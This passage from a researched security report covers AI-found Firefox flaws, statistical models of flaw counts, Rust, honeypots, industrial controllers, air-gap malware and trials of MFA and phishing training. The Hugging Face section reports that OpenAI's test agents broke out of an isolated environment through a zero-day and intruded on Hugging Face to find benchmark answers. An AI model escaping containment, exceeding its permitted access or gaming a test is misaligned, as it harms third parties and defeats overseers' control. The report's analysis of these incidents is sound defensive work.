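The claim that the defects are finite is true of any fixed version of a program, since a finite text can contain only finitely many mistakes. That was equally true in 1988, so it is not a new reason for optimism. The claim that defenders can find them all matters more, and the evidence for it is weaker. People who had read the explanation of a flaw may easily have overestimated how many researchers would have spotted it. Two of the flaws that Mozilla published had been in the code for 15 and 20 years, and another involved an overflow that fuzzers had missed for years. If flaws can survive that long, a decade with few discoveries in old code is only modest evidence that few remain, which also makes the decline in OpenBSD harder to interpret.

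Mozilla's engineers were more cautious two weeks after the announcement, writing that they had not found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. OpenAI found 81 more six months later, which supports their view. Some of those may have entered the code after April, but the spring searches did not eliminate serious flaws. The proportion rated high also hardly changed, from 66% of the 271 flaws in April to 65% of the 167 in October.

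Mozilla concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the argument could fail. If AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws could become harder to find at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla therefore wants people to keep browsers and operating systems comprehensible. Searching today's code cannot ensure this, because it depends on how programmers work in future.

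### What a monthly count can and cannot show

Suppose, with invented figures, that programmers add 20 flaws to a browser each month and its defenders find 10% of the flaws in it each month. The number of flaws settles at 200, because 10% of 200 is 20 and the defenders then remove flaws as fast as the programmers add them. In general, if b is the number of flaws added each month and r is the share found, the stock settles at

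b / r.

Now the defenders get a better tool that finds 40% of the stock each month. In the first month they find 80 flaws instead of 20. Someone who looked only at the count would think the browser had become four times worse. The count then falls month by month until it is back at 20, and by then the stock has shrunk from 200 to 50.

The monthly count is the same before and after, although the browser has a quarter as many flaws. A low, steady count therefore measures how fast programmers are adding flaws, and is almost no help in estimating how many are left. In this model, the flaws never run out unless programmers stop adding them. If AI helped programmers write twice as much code of the same quality, the number of flaws would settle at 100, twice the level reached with the better tool.

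Firefox's spring figures look like those from the first month with a better tool. We can't tell from the model how far along the curve Mozilla is now, because r and b are unknown. Mozilla has tried to change both. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla now checks new code changes for flaws, and that since February it has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025.

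Changes in how flaws are recorded also distort the counts. Each publicly listed vulnerability normally gets a CVE number, and many people count these. In Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 flaws found by its staff under three CVE numbers. It credited Anthropic with three others, for reports Anthropic had sent months earlier. One reader of Schneier's blog compared those three with the announced 271 and suspected exaggeration.

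Mozilla has since stopped grouping memory flaws this way and now publishes a separate advisory for each one. This change alone could turn three CVE numbers into several hundred, even if the number of flaws stayed the same. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because software makers don't have to assign numbers to flaws they discover themselves. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes every flaw it finds can therefore appear less secure than one that doesn't disclose its own findings.

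Counts per release have a similar problem, because Firefox moved to a shorter release cycle in September. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) gives the new interval between main versions as two weeks, with small updates in between. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159.0.1* (2026) lists one vulnerability fixed in the update of 3 November, and its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026) lists two fixed in the update of 17 November. A chart of 167, 1 and 2 would mostly show the difference between a main version and a small update, though it might seem to show that Firefox had nearly run out of flaws.

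### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of flaws in a program from two independent searches.

Suppose one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 flaws are in both lists. The second search found 40 of the first search's 100, so it seems to find about 40% of what is there. If its 80 flaws are 40% of the total, the total is 200. In symbols, with n₁ and n₂ for the two counts and m for the overlap,

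N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 100 × 80 / 40 = 200.

Together the searches found 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 60.

The estimate assumes that a flaw in one list is no more likely than any other to be in the second list. In practice some flaws are easier to find, and both searches tend to find those. The overlap then exaggerates how thorough the searches were. Suppose the program really has 320 flaws, of which 60 are easy and 260 are hard:

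| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 60 | 260 | 320 |
| Found by the first search | 48 | 52 | 100 |
| Found by the second search | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Found by both | 32 | 8 | 40 |

Within each column the two searches are independent. For example, the second search finds two thirds of all the easy flaws and two thirds of the 48 that the first search found. Yet the totals are again 100, 80 and 40, so the formula still gives 200. The owner would expect 60 more flaws when there are 180. Two language models trained on similar text and given similar instructions could easily share blind spots, so an estimate based on them would probably be too low. A flaw that neither search could find does not affect the estimate.

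The estimated total can also be too high. Mozilla directs its models to particular files and functions, and if two teams searched different files, they would find few of the same flaws, which would raise the estimate.

The Firefox record lacks the numbers for such an estimate because Mozilla had repaired the flaws from the spring before OpenAI reported its own, so OpenAI's model had no chance to find them again. To estimate how many flaws remain, Mozilla could have two teams independently search all of the same version and compare their lists before repairing anything. This would delay repairs, though perhaps only by days, and would give Mozilla better evidence than another large count about whether the flaws are running out.

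The overlap also matters for Rescorla's argument. If defenders and attackers mostly find the same flaws, each repair is likely to remove one that an attacker has found, but if they seldom do, most of the attackers' flaws remain after the defenders have repaired theirs.

### Removing a whole kind of flaw

Defenders don't need to search for a kind of flaw if they can make it impossible. According to OpenNET, most of the vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159 were mistakes in handling memory, like the one in fingerd that let in the 1988 worm. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of these mistakes, except in sections of code where the programmer switches the checks off.

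Google has published the best figures on this, for Android. Its programmers began writing most new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and Google's Jeff Vander Stoep reported in *Rust in Android* (November 2025) that the share had fallen below 20%. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

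Vander Stoep also compared the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and caught it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Google's older C and C++ code. One flaw is a tiny sample, so Google may have been lucky, but even if the true average were 5.6 flaws in 5 million lines, about the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for a count of one, Rust would still have around 900 times fewer flaws per line. A stronger objection is that people have had many years to find flaws in the C and C++ code, while much of the Rust is new. That could shrink the gap but probably not close it.

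Google leaves old code alone on the assumption that its flaws run out. In a 2024 post, Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, because people have had time to find them. Firefox's 15- and 20-year-old flaws are a reason to be careful with that estimate, which can include only flaws that somebody has found. Even so, rewriting everything is seldom an option. Mozilla helped develop the use of Rust in browsers but says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++, and Rust doesn't prevent flaws such as a missing permission check.

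Smaller design changes can also remove a route of attack. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects take their default properties. Mozilla's engineers froze these templates in the most privileged part of the browser instead of repairing each case. When they later read the logs of their AI searches, they found many attempts to use this route, all of which had failed, but a count of repaired flaws would not include that success.

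### Repairs that reveal the flaw

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the new tools favour defenders, provided defenders can repair the flaws and get the repairs to users quickly. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a repair as soon as Mozilla adds it, before users receive it in an update. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw and attack anyone who still has the old version.

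This once took a skilled person a lot of time. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an AI model could do it alone. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download and run, up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything. This worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version.

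The setup cost much more, at over $100,000 including failed experiments. Spending a similar sum on Google's Chrome browser produced no working attack, but the researchers don't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. OpenAI's tests on Linux suggest that models are improving fast at this work. GPT-6 Cyber turned 948 known Linux flaws into working exploits, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same research tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

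Firefox now gets an update every week. If Mozilla publishes a repair just after one update and ships it in the next, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has five days to use it, and longer against people who put off updating. So a repair can make users less safe until they update, as Rescorla feared, though it makes the next version safer. Leaving the flaw unrepaired would be a poor choice, because an attacker with a similar model could find it without Mozilla's help.

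Mozilla is trying to limit what attackers can learn from its repairs. Antipov reports that it has resumed keeping certain tests secret until a repair has shipped, since a test for an old flaw also shows how to trigger it. It also plans to publish repairs to the code that displays pages and repairs to the sandbox at different times. An attacker would then learn about one of the two flaws needed and have to find the other independently. That would make attacks harder but wouldn't rule them out. In Epoch AI's attacks on the most recent versions, GLM 5.3 combined a flaw revealed by a repair with one that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.

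## Case reports and measurements on network connection and isolation

An attacker who knows about an unrepaired flaw still has to get data to a computer that has it. Pulling out the network cable stops anyone on the internet from doing so. Every network link adds some risk, and some people conclude that no connected computer is secure. But the amount of risk depends heavily on the kind of link, and attackers have also got into computers that had no link at all.

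### What a connection adds

Only people who can get into the house, or get a USB drive into it, can attack a home computer that has no network link, but anyone online can try to attack a connected one. A connection also means that more code handles data from strangers, including the software in the wireless card, the operating system's network code and the browser or mail program. A flaw in any of these may let an attacker in, as the flaw in fingerd did in 1988. If a malicious program finds tax returns on a connected computer, it can send them to a thief in seconds, while somebody would have to carry the files away from an offline one.

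An owner can often choose a link that has some of these effects without the others. The table lists the arrangements roughly from least to most exposed.

| Arrangement | What can come in | What can go out |
|---|---|---|
| No link | Only what people carry | Only what people carry |
| One-way link out | Only what people carry | Data sent to one receiver |
| One-way link in | Data from one sender | Only what people carry |
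| Outbound to a short list of addresses | Replies from those addresses | Data sent to those addresses |
| Open outbound | Replies from any address the computer contacts | Data sent to any address |
| Open inbound | Messages from anyone, at any time | Usually data sent to any address |

The first row describes an air gap, which separates a computer from every outside network. It is the only setup listed with no network risk.

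A data diode is a device that creates a one-way link. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, so no software flaw can make data flow backwards. The diode's direction determines what it protects. A power station can use one to send temperature readings to engineers elsewhere, and nobody on the engineers' network can send a command back through it. An intelligence agency may point it the other way, to bring in documents while keeping its secrets inside. Malware could still arrive with the documents and delete files, but it couldn't send any out through the diode.

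Data diodes are awkward to use because they can't carry a confirmation back to the sender. Most network programs wait for one, so a diode needs special software on both sides, and the receiver can't request missing data.

If a computer can exchange messages only with a short list of addresses, an attacker on the internet first has to take over one of those addresses or find a flaw in a service there. With open outbound access, the attacker only has to get the computer to contact a malicious address, for example by emailing the owner a link. Most home computers are set up this way, because the router discards incoming messages that aren't replies to something a device in the house sent. With open inbound access, the attacker doesn't need the owner to do anything.

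### How soon strangers arrive

Researchers use honeypots, decoy computers with no real users, to measure the exposure of machines that accept inbound connections from the internet. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a decoy, so almost every message it receives comes from someone scanning the internet or attempting an attack.

*What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026), published by APNIC, which hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes a decoy at the University of Dhaka that accepted connections to two remote-login services. The first attack came in less than an hour. Over twelve days, the decoy received connections from 4,262 addresses, with 63,247 contacts in total, or about one every 16 seconds.

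The post describes all of these as attacks, but only 14 led to an attempt to download malware. It is unclear whether this means 14 contacts or 14 addresses, but the share is below 0.4% either way. Many of the serious attempts used default or common passwords, and a decent password is a very good defence against that. If each of the 63,247 contacts had been a different guess at a password of eight random lower-case letters, the chance that one of them was right would have been 63,247 in 26⁸, or about 1 in 3.3 million.

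Attackers can compromise a badly configured machine much sooner. In 2021 the security company Palo Alto Networks set up decoys with deliberately insecure services. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2021), attackers found and compromised some of them within minutes, while companies usually take days or months to repair a vulnerability.

Attackers have also started to look for computers that run language models. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running such models on one's own machine that doesn't ask for a password by default. The decoys, two in a commercial data centre and two at a university, recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses in 84 days. Most were automated attempts to find out what was running. Others were attempts to do harm, such as by installing cryptocurrency-mining software, reading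 files outside the permitted folder or injecting prompts.

The total number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests, about 22% of everything the four decoys recorded, while the typical address sent two or three. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, so an owner who runs a single decoy will miss many of them.

Exposure varies a lot between services, so the conclusion in APNIC's post that attackers will find and probe any exposed system within minutes is too strong. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) reports on a decoy that imitated a hospital system from November 2024 to August 2025. Its service for X-ray images and other scans received between 4 and 22 probes a day, compared with more than 5,000 contacts a day in Dhaka. The researchers saw no sign that anyone was searching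 the whole internet for the other two services, which carry other medical data. One decoy isn't enough to rule out such searches, and attackers could begin them at any time, but a hospital that exposed those services in 2025 probably attracted less attention than the Dhaka figures suggest.

None of these figures applies directly to a laptop behind a home router, whose owner has more to fear from email and websites.

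### Industrial controllers on the open internet

Waterworks, factories and power grids use industrial controllers, small computers that open valves and start pumps. Many of these controllers are reachable from the open internet, although estimates of the number vary.

Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, searched Shodan, a commercial database of devices that respond when contacted over the internet. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) uses the company's own scans. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) counted only one American brand's exposed controllers, during a campaign against that brand.

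| Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 68,243 | August 2025 (publication) | Devices in Shodan that matched searches for 15 industrial protocols |
| About 129,000 | 2024 | Machines running industrial services or related tools, from Censys' scans |
| About 134,000 | Early 2026 | The same |
| 5,219 | April 2026 | Machines that answered in one protocol and identified themselves as Rockwell Automation/Allen-Bradley |

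Shodan and Censys look for different things, so the difference between the first and third rows doesn't show that the number doubled in a year. Censys' own figures rose by only about 4% in two years.

Some of the "controllers" are decoys. *Rouxii* (2026), a paper on AI systems that recognise decoys, cites a census of roughly 150,000 exposed industrial systems in which about one in five was a decoy or otherwise anomalous. If the same share applied to Censys' latest count, and Censys had not already removed any such systems, about 107,000 real machines would remain. Shodan labels the decoys it recognises, but Rodda and Mavroudis treat the number labelled as a minimum because Shodan can miss well-made decoys.

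A stranger who can reach a machine can't necessarily control it, but with some controllers little more is needed. Modbus, a common industrial protocol, lets another computer read and change a controller's memory, and it has no passwords or encryption.

On 30 July 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that attackers were getting into exposed controllers at water and wastewater systems. According to Censys, they changed passwords to lock operators out and changed network addresses to disconnect the controllers. Some places had to tell residents to boil their water, and staff ran equipment by hand for long periods. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency reported incidents in at least seven states. These incidents show that the danger is real, but a utility couldn't use them to calculate its own yearly risk without knowing how many controllers the attackers tried to get into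 and how many they succeeded with.

Many controllers for equipment such as water pumps are in pump houses, substations and remote wells with no staff, where a mobile internet connection may be the only practical way to manage them. About 70% of the machines Censys counted are on consumer or mobile networks. Public records for these machines often name the phone company instead of the utility, so a researcher who finds an exposed pump may have no way to warn its owner. Some owners may not know their equipment is online. CISA warned that contractors sometimes install mobile modems without documenting them.

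These operators need a link to their equipment, but the equipment rarely needs to accept connections from everyone. If a pump accepted connections only from the utility's own network, staff could still control it remotely, and the automated scans that fill the decoys' logs would get no answer.

### Malware that crosses an air gap

In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that had sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, even though their network had no link to the internet. It could travel on USB drives, and it exploited a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut files, so opening an infected drive's folder was enough to run it. Stuxnet's makers couldn't count on sending it orders once it was inside, so they built the whole plan into the worm. It changed the centrifuges' speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

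In 2008, a worm called agent.btz got into classified US military networks. William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that the breach began when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East.

The security firm ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known set of malicious programs built to pass data across an air gap. It counted 17, some of them 15 years apart. All 17 used USB drives, attacked Windows computers and included some form of spying. More than three quarters used malicious shortcuts or files that Windows opens automatically when someone plugs in a drive. About half could only send stolen data out, so their makers had to decide in advance what to steal.

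The 2019 attack on a South Asian embassy in Belarus shows how a spy can reach an isolated computer. ESET attributes it to a group called GoldenJackal. In ESET's reconstruction, malware on an online computer copied itself to a USB drive when one was plugged in, probably disguised as a folder. An employee then carried the drive to an isolated computer and opened the folder. The drive brought back information about that computer on its next trip and took in the attackers' reply on the one after, so each exchange was delayed by hours or days. ESET inferred parts of this from the group's other tools, because it never saw the program that infected the drive or the one that copied stolen files onto it.

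GoldenJackal used a second set of tools against a government body in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. Attackers still use removable drives to pass commands and stolen files to and from air-gapped networks. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes new tools from a North Korean group that work this way. Zscaler, the security company Park works for, discovered the tools in December 2025.

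These cases prove that attackers can cross the gap, but not how often they do. Nobody knows how many isolated networks there are or how many attempts failed. If attackers had reached 100 isolated networks, that would be 10% of 1,000 networks but only 0.1% of 100,000.

The number of known attacks is also lower than the true number. Security companies learn about new malware largely from reports that their products send back, and isolated computers don't send any. The 17 in ESET's review don't include the tools used in the embassy attack, which happened two years before the review was published, because ESET hadn't yet described them publicly. Several of the 17 had been active for years before anyone exposed them.

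According to ESET, breaching an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaching an online one, and only the skilled, persistent groups that usually work for governments had built tools to do it. An air gap would therefore give strong protection to a home user worried about ordinary criminals, but less to a foreign ministry, which has to defend against those groups.

### Signals through heat, sound and radio

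The best-known research on air gaps, by Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, has shown that malware can signal through a computer's heat, the noise of its parts or the radio waves it gives off. In BitWhisper, a 2015 experiment, one computer signalled by warming up and cooling down, and a second, up to 40 centimetres away, detected the changes with its built-in temperature sensors.

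BitWhisper carried at most eight bits an hour. At that speed, a 20-character password, at eight bits per character, would take 20 hours to send, and a one-megabyte photograph would take more than a century. Radio methods are much faster, but they also need a receiver nearby.

All of these methods need malware already on the isolated computer. Most of the experiments are about getting data out, so an attacker still has to get the malware in, perhaps on a USB drive. The same drive could often carry the stolen files back far faster.

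ESET found no publicly confirmed case in which attackers had used such a channel. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because the signal would be harder to notice than a USB drive and isolated computers report so little. It is still a good reason to deal with USB drives first, as ESET recommends, since shielding a room against radio leaks would not stop an attack through a drive that an employee brings in.

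### What isolation costs

Files still have to get in and out of an isolated network, and Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* points out that people can transfer them only by connecting a physical device, such as a USB drive or an external disk. This takes staff time and keeps open the route that all the known attacks used.

Software updates for an isolated computer illustrate the difficulty. If one drive in a thousand carried malware (an invented figure), an owner who brought in updates every week would make 52 trips a year, with about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵²) that at least one drive was infected. Monthly updates would lower the chance to 1.2%, but known flaws would then stay unrepaired for up to a month. Write-once discs help a little because malware can't use them to carry files out, though they can still bring it in.

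Owners of isolated equipment often put off updates for much longer. Rodda and Mavroudis found exposed controllers whose software had critical flaws that had been public for years. They suspect that operators don't want to stop the equipment for an update or risk breaking it. Many rely instead on a guarded boundary around the network, which Rodda and Mavroudis call a single point of failure because nothing else stops an attacker who gets past it. The controllers in their study were on the internet, so for them the boundary had already failed. ESET's Alexis Dorais-Joncas says in the announcement of the company's review that isolation adds protection but is "not a silver bullet", since attackers can still exploit old software and careless staff.

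The owner of an isolated network also loses most outside help with monitoring. If a new kind of malware appears on thousands of online computers, a security company can spot it on one and protect the rest. But the owner of an isolated network has to collect and study its records locally, which few organisations have the staff to do well.

For most people, the biggest drawback of disconnecting a computer is that it does less. A home computer without a network connection would still be more useful than Spafford's machine in concrete, but its AI assistant couldn't receive new mail to read. If a remote pump were disconnected, someone would have to drive out to it whenever a setting had to change.

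### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Many organisations choose a very narrow network connection to get some of the benefits of being connected. In July 2026, such an arrangement failed at OpenAI when AI agents that were supposed to stay contained attacked it.

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's internal infrastructure. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that services use to identify themselves. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. It didn't yet know who was responsible.

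Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. The company had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit vulnerabilities. For the test, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and left off the filters that normally block it. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

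OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated. It had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through an internal service that fetched them from outside. The models found a zero-day vulnerability in that service, used it to get out of the test environment, and eventually reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the models were fixated on solving the test.

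In the earlier table, this was an outbound link to a very short list. The list limited where the models could send data at first, and they had to use a substantial amount of computing to get past it. But the permitted service was itself a program that handled input from the models, so it was part of the attack surface. OpenAI had also relied on software meant mainly for fetching packages to contain the models.

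The intrusion at Hugging Face left a record of more than 17,000 events. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, notes that the agents' actions took place over four and a half days, or about one every 22 seconds, and that most led nowhere. The Dhaka decoy received contacts even more often, but mostly from many unrelated machines. The agents at Hugging Face dropped failed attempts, returned to earlier leads and combined ordinary weaknesses until they had a way in. Lorica concludes that owners should stop relying on obscurity or on attackers losing patience. Being hard to find does little to protect an internal service that no human intruder would bother to look for.

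Hugging Face's automated monitoring flagged the activity, and OpenAI's security team found anomalies on its own side. But there had been earlier chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covers OpenAI's August technical report, says the company found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

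The incident proves that capable models can get out through a single permitted service. We can't estimate from it how often they would, because the accounts don't include the number of comparable tests that ended without an escape. In its July review, OpenAI found nothing else as severe, although it did find a few cases of models using login details left exposed on other websites. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had asked the models to attack software and had removed some of the safeguards that customers' versions have.

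OpenAI responded by tightening its infrastructure controls, accepting that this would slow research. Anthropic, after its own incidents, went further in October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI could also have removed this route by copying the packages into the test environment beforehand and cutting the link, but a test would then have stalled whenever a model needed a package that had not been copied.

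## Trials and field studies of partial protection

Most people protect their computers with admittedly imperfect measures, such as a code sent to a phone or a course on spotting fraudulent email. Researchers can test whether these measures reduce harm by comparing people who have the protection with people who don't. The protection stopped nearly every attack in some studies but made hardly any difference in the best-designed one.

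### Google's study of hijacked accounts

Google sometimes asks for a second proof of identity, called a login challenge, when a sign-in looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new country. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues measured how often these challenges stopped real attackers between February and May 2018. They sampled 300,000 challenges to automated programs (bots), 50,867 to phishers who had stolen people's passwords, and 453 to attackers who had singled out 214 victims.

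The table gives the share of challenges the attackers did not pass, with 95% error margins. A dash means there were fewer than ten cases.

| Second proof of identity | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | – |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Code sent by text message | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% ± 1 | 92% ± 3 | – |
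| Naming the backup email address | 73% ± 2 | 68% ± 1 | 79% ± 26 |
| Naming the recovery phone number | 100% ± 16 | 26% ± 1 | 50% ± 20 |
| Naming the place of the last sign-in | 100% ± 28 | 10% ± 2 | – |

Questions about facts did badly against phishers because a victim who types a password into a fake page will often type a phone number too. The researchers think attackers got past text-message codes in much the same way. The attacker enters the stolen password on the real site, Google texts the victim a code, which the victim types into the fake page, and the attacker uses it before it expires. A phone prompt is harder to abuse because it also shows the type and location of the device signing in.

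A security key is a small device that computes its reply partly from the website's address, so a reply meant for a fake page is useless on the real one, even if the victim suspects nothing. This is a better reason to trust keys than the figures are. With a margin of 28 points, keys might have stopped as few as 72% of phishers, and the sample contains only two targeted attacks on accounts with keys, both of which failed. The statement by Thomas and Moscicki (2019) in *New research*, a summary for Google's users, that no user who relied only on keys fell victim to targeted phishing is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

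The percentages in the table also count each challenge separately, including skipped challenges as ones the attacker didn't pass. Phishers skipped 45% of the phone prompts, and some may have got in another way. Some targeted attackers faced as many as nine challenges before they succeeded. If a texted code stops 76% of attempts, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries twice has a 42% chance of getting in. When the researchers counted by account instead, Google's whole system had stopped 92% of the phishing attacks and more than 99.99% of the bots.

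The study includes only attackers whom Google had already identified, so it could have missed a more skilful group. The challenges also hinder legitimate users. In one experiment, 38% of them did not have their phone to hand when Google asked for it, although more than 97% of users who faced a challenge got into their accounts soon afterwards.

### Microsoft's comparison of business accounts

Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity that the user has registered in advance. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) compared Microsoft's business accounts with and without MFA between April and September 2022.

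Microsoft can't count every break-in directly, because many victims change their password and tell nobody. Specialists therefore reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions, and the researchers scaled up the results. Among accounts with MFA, for example, the specialists confirmed 1,525 break-ins. The researchers estimated that these were about 2.6% of the true number, which makes the total about 59,400. That was 0.0079% of accounts with MFA, compared with an estimated 1.0071% of accounts without it, so the reduction in risk is

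1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.2%.

The main weakness is that nobody assigned MFA at random. Organisations that require it may also install updates sooner or employ better administrators, which could explain some of the reduction. Those differences are unlikely to explain most of it, because the compromise rates differ by a factor of about 127. Even if the accounts without MFA were ten times as easy to break into for other reasons, MFA would still account for a 92% reduction.

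The study's second sample largely avoids this problem. The researchers searched 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords and found 7,861 that had MFA and had been attacked using the leaked password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks, most of which would probably have succeeded without it. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time and Microsoft's app just under 1%. Meyer and colleagues call text messages 40.8% less effective, which is misleading. The app failed about 41% less often, but both methods stopped more than 98% of attacks.

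Google and Microsoft were both evaluating their own products, and attackers have had years since to get better at relaying codes. But the measured effects are so large that MFA would be worth using even if the true figures were much lower.

### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations for taking basic precautions, such as installing updates promptly and limiting who has administrator rights. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance. She said the government could now prove that the scheme improved security.

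The lower claim rate among certified organisations doesn't prove that certification prevents claims, because organisations choose whether to apply. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million that were eligible. Those that volunteered were probably unusually careful already. If careful organisations made 8 claims a year per 1,000 policies, uncertified organisations averaged 100, and only careful ones applied, certified organisations would make 92% fewer claims per policy even if the certificate had no effect.

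Certified and uncertified organisations may also have different insurance. Many providers bundle insurance with the certificate, often for free, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). If the 92% figure includes those policies, it compares organisations that bought insurance with some that received it with their certificate. Those that received it might claim less often because they had smaller policies or had forgotten they were insured.

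CyberSmart's post contains two 80% figures that are easy to confuse. The first is an earlier estimate from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims, which has the same selection problem. The second comes from a survey in Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), in which 80% of organisations agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common attack, but the survey did not measure losses.

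The Record points out that cyberattacks in Britain were at record highs when Clark gave the speech. This is poor evidence against the scheme, since the scheme could have stopped every attack on its members and still barely changed the national total. The precautions are sensible and probably help. To find out how much, the government could offer free certificates to a random half of a few thousand small firms, give all of them the same insurance, and compare their claims.

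### A randomised trial of phishing training

UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California, ran a trial of this kind on its own staff. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 19,789 employees. The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent every employee a simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, and each group had a different kind of page. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

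Training lowered the share of employees who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Across the ten emails the hospital used, about 13.8% of untrained employees clicked, compared with 12.0% of trained ones. The sample is large enough that the difference is probably real, but such a small reduction would do little to keep attackers out. In an office of 20 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks would fall from 95% to 92%.

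The hospital also required a security course every year. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

The content of the email mattered much more than the training. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. A company with no control group could send the vacation email in January and the password email in August, then report a 94% drop in clicks even if nobody had learned anything. This may explain some of the better results in earlier studies. Other strong results came from laboratories, where volunteers spent time on the lessons. At the hospital, employees immediately closed between 37% and 51% of the training pages, depending on the kind of page, and finished only 24%.

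Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on later emails than those who received one and didn't finish. Because employees chose whether to finish, this comparison has the same selection problem as the insurance figures. Ho and colleagues think the lesson caused some of the difference, because people who finished the non-interactive pages did no better than people who closed them.

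The trial covered one organisation and measured clicks, not stolen passwords. The researchers didn't study whether training also made employees quicker to report suspicious emails, and the error page may have taught the control group something. But before the trial, the case for this training looked about as good as the case for MFA, because both are popular and experts recommend both. Researchers found the large difference in their effects only by measuring them.

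Ho and colleagues suggest spending the money on security keys, or on password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. These protect employees who click, and 56% of the hospital's staff clicked at least once in eight months.

### Lockdown Mode

Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022 for people whom governments might attack with spyware such as Pegasus. It is an optional setting that reduces a phone's attack surface by switching features off or restricting them:

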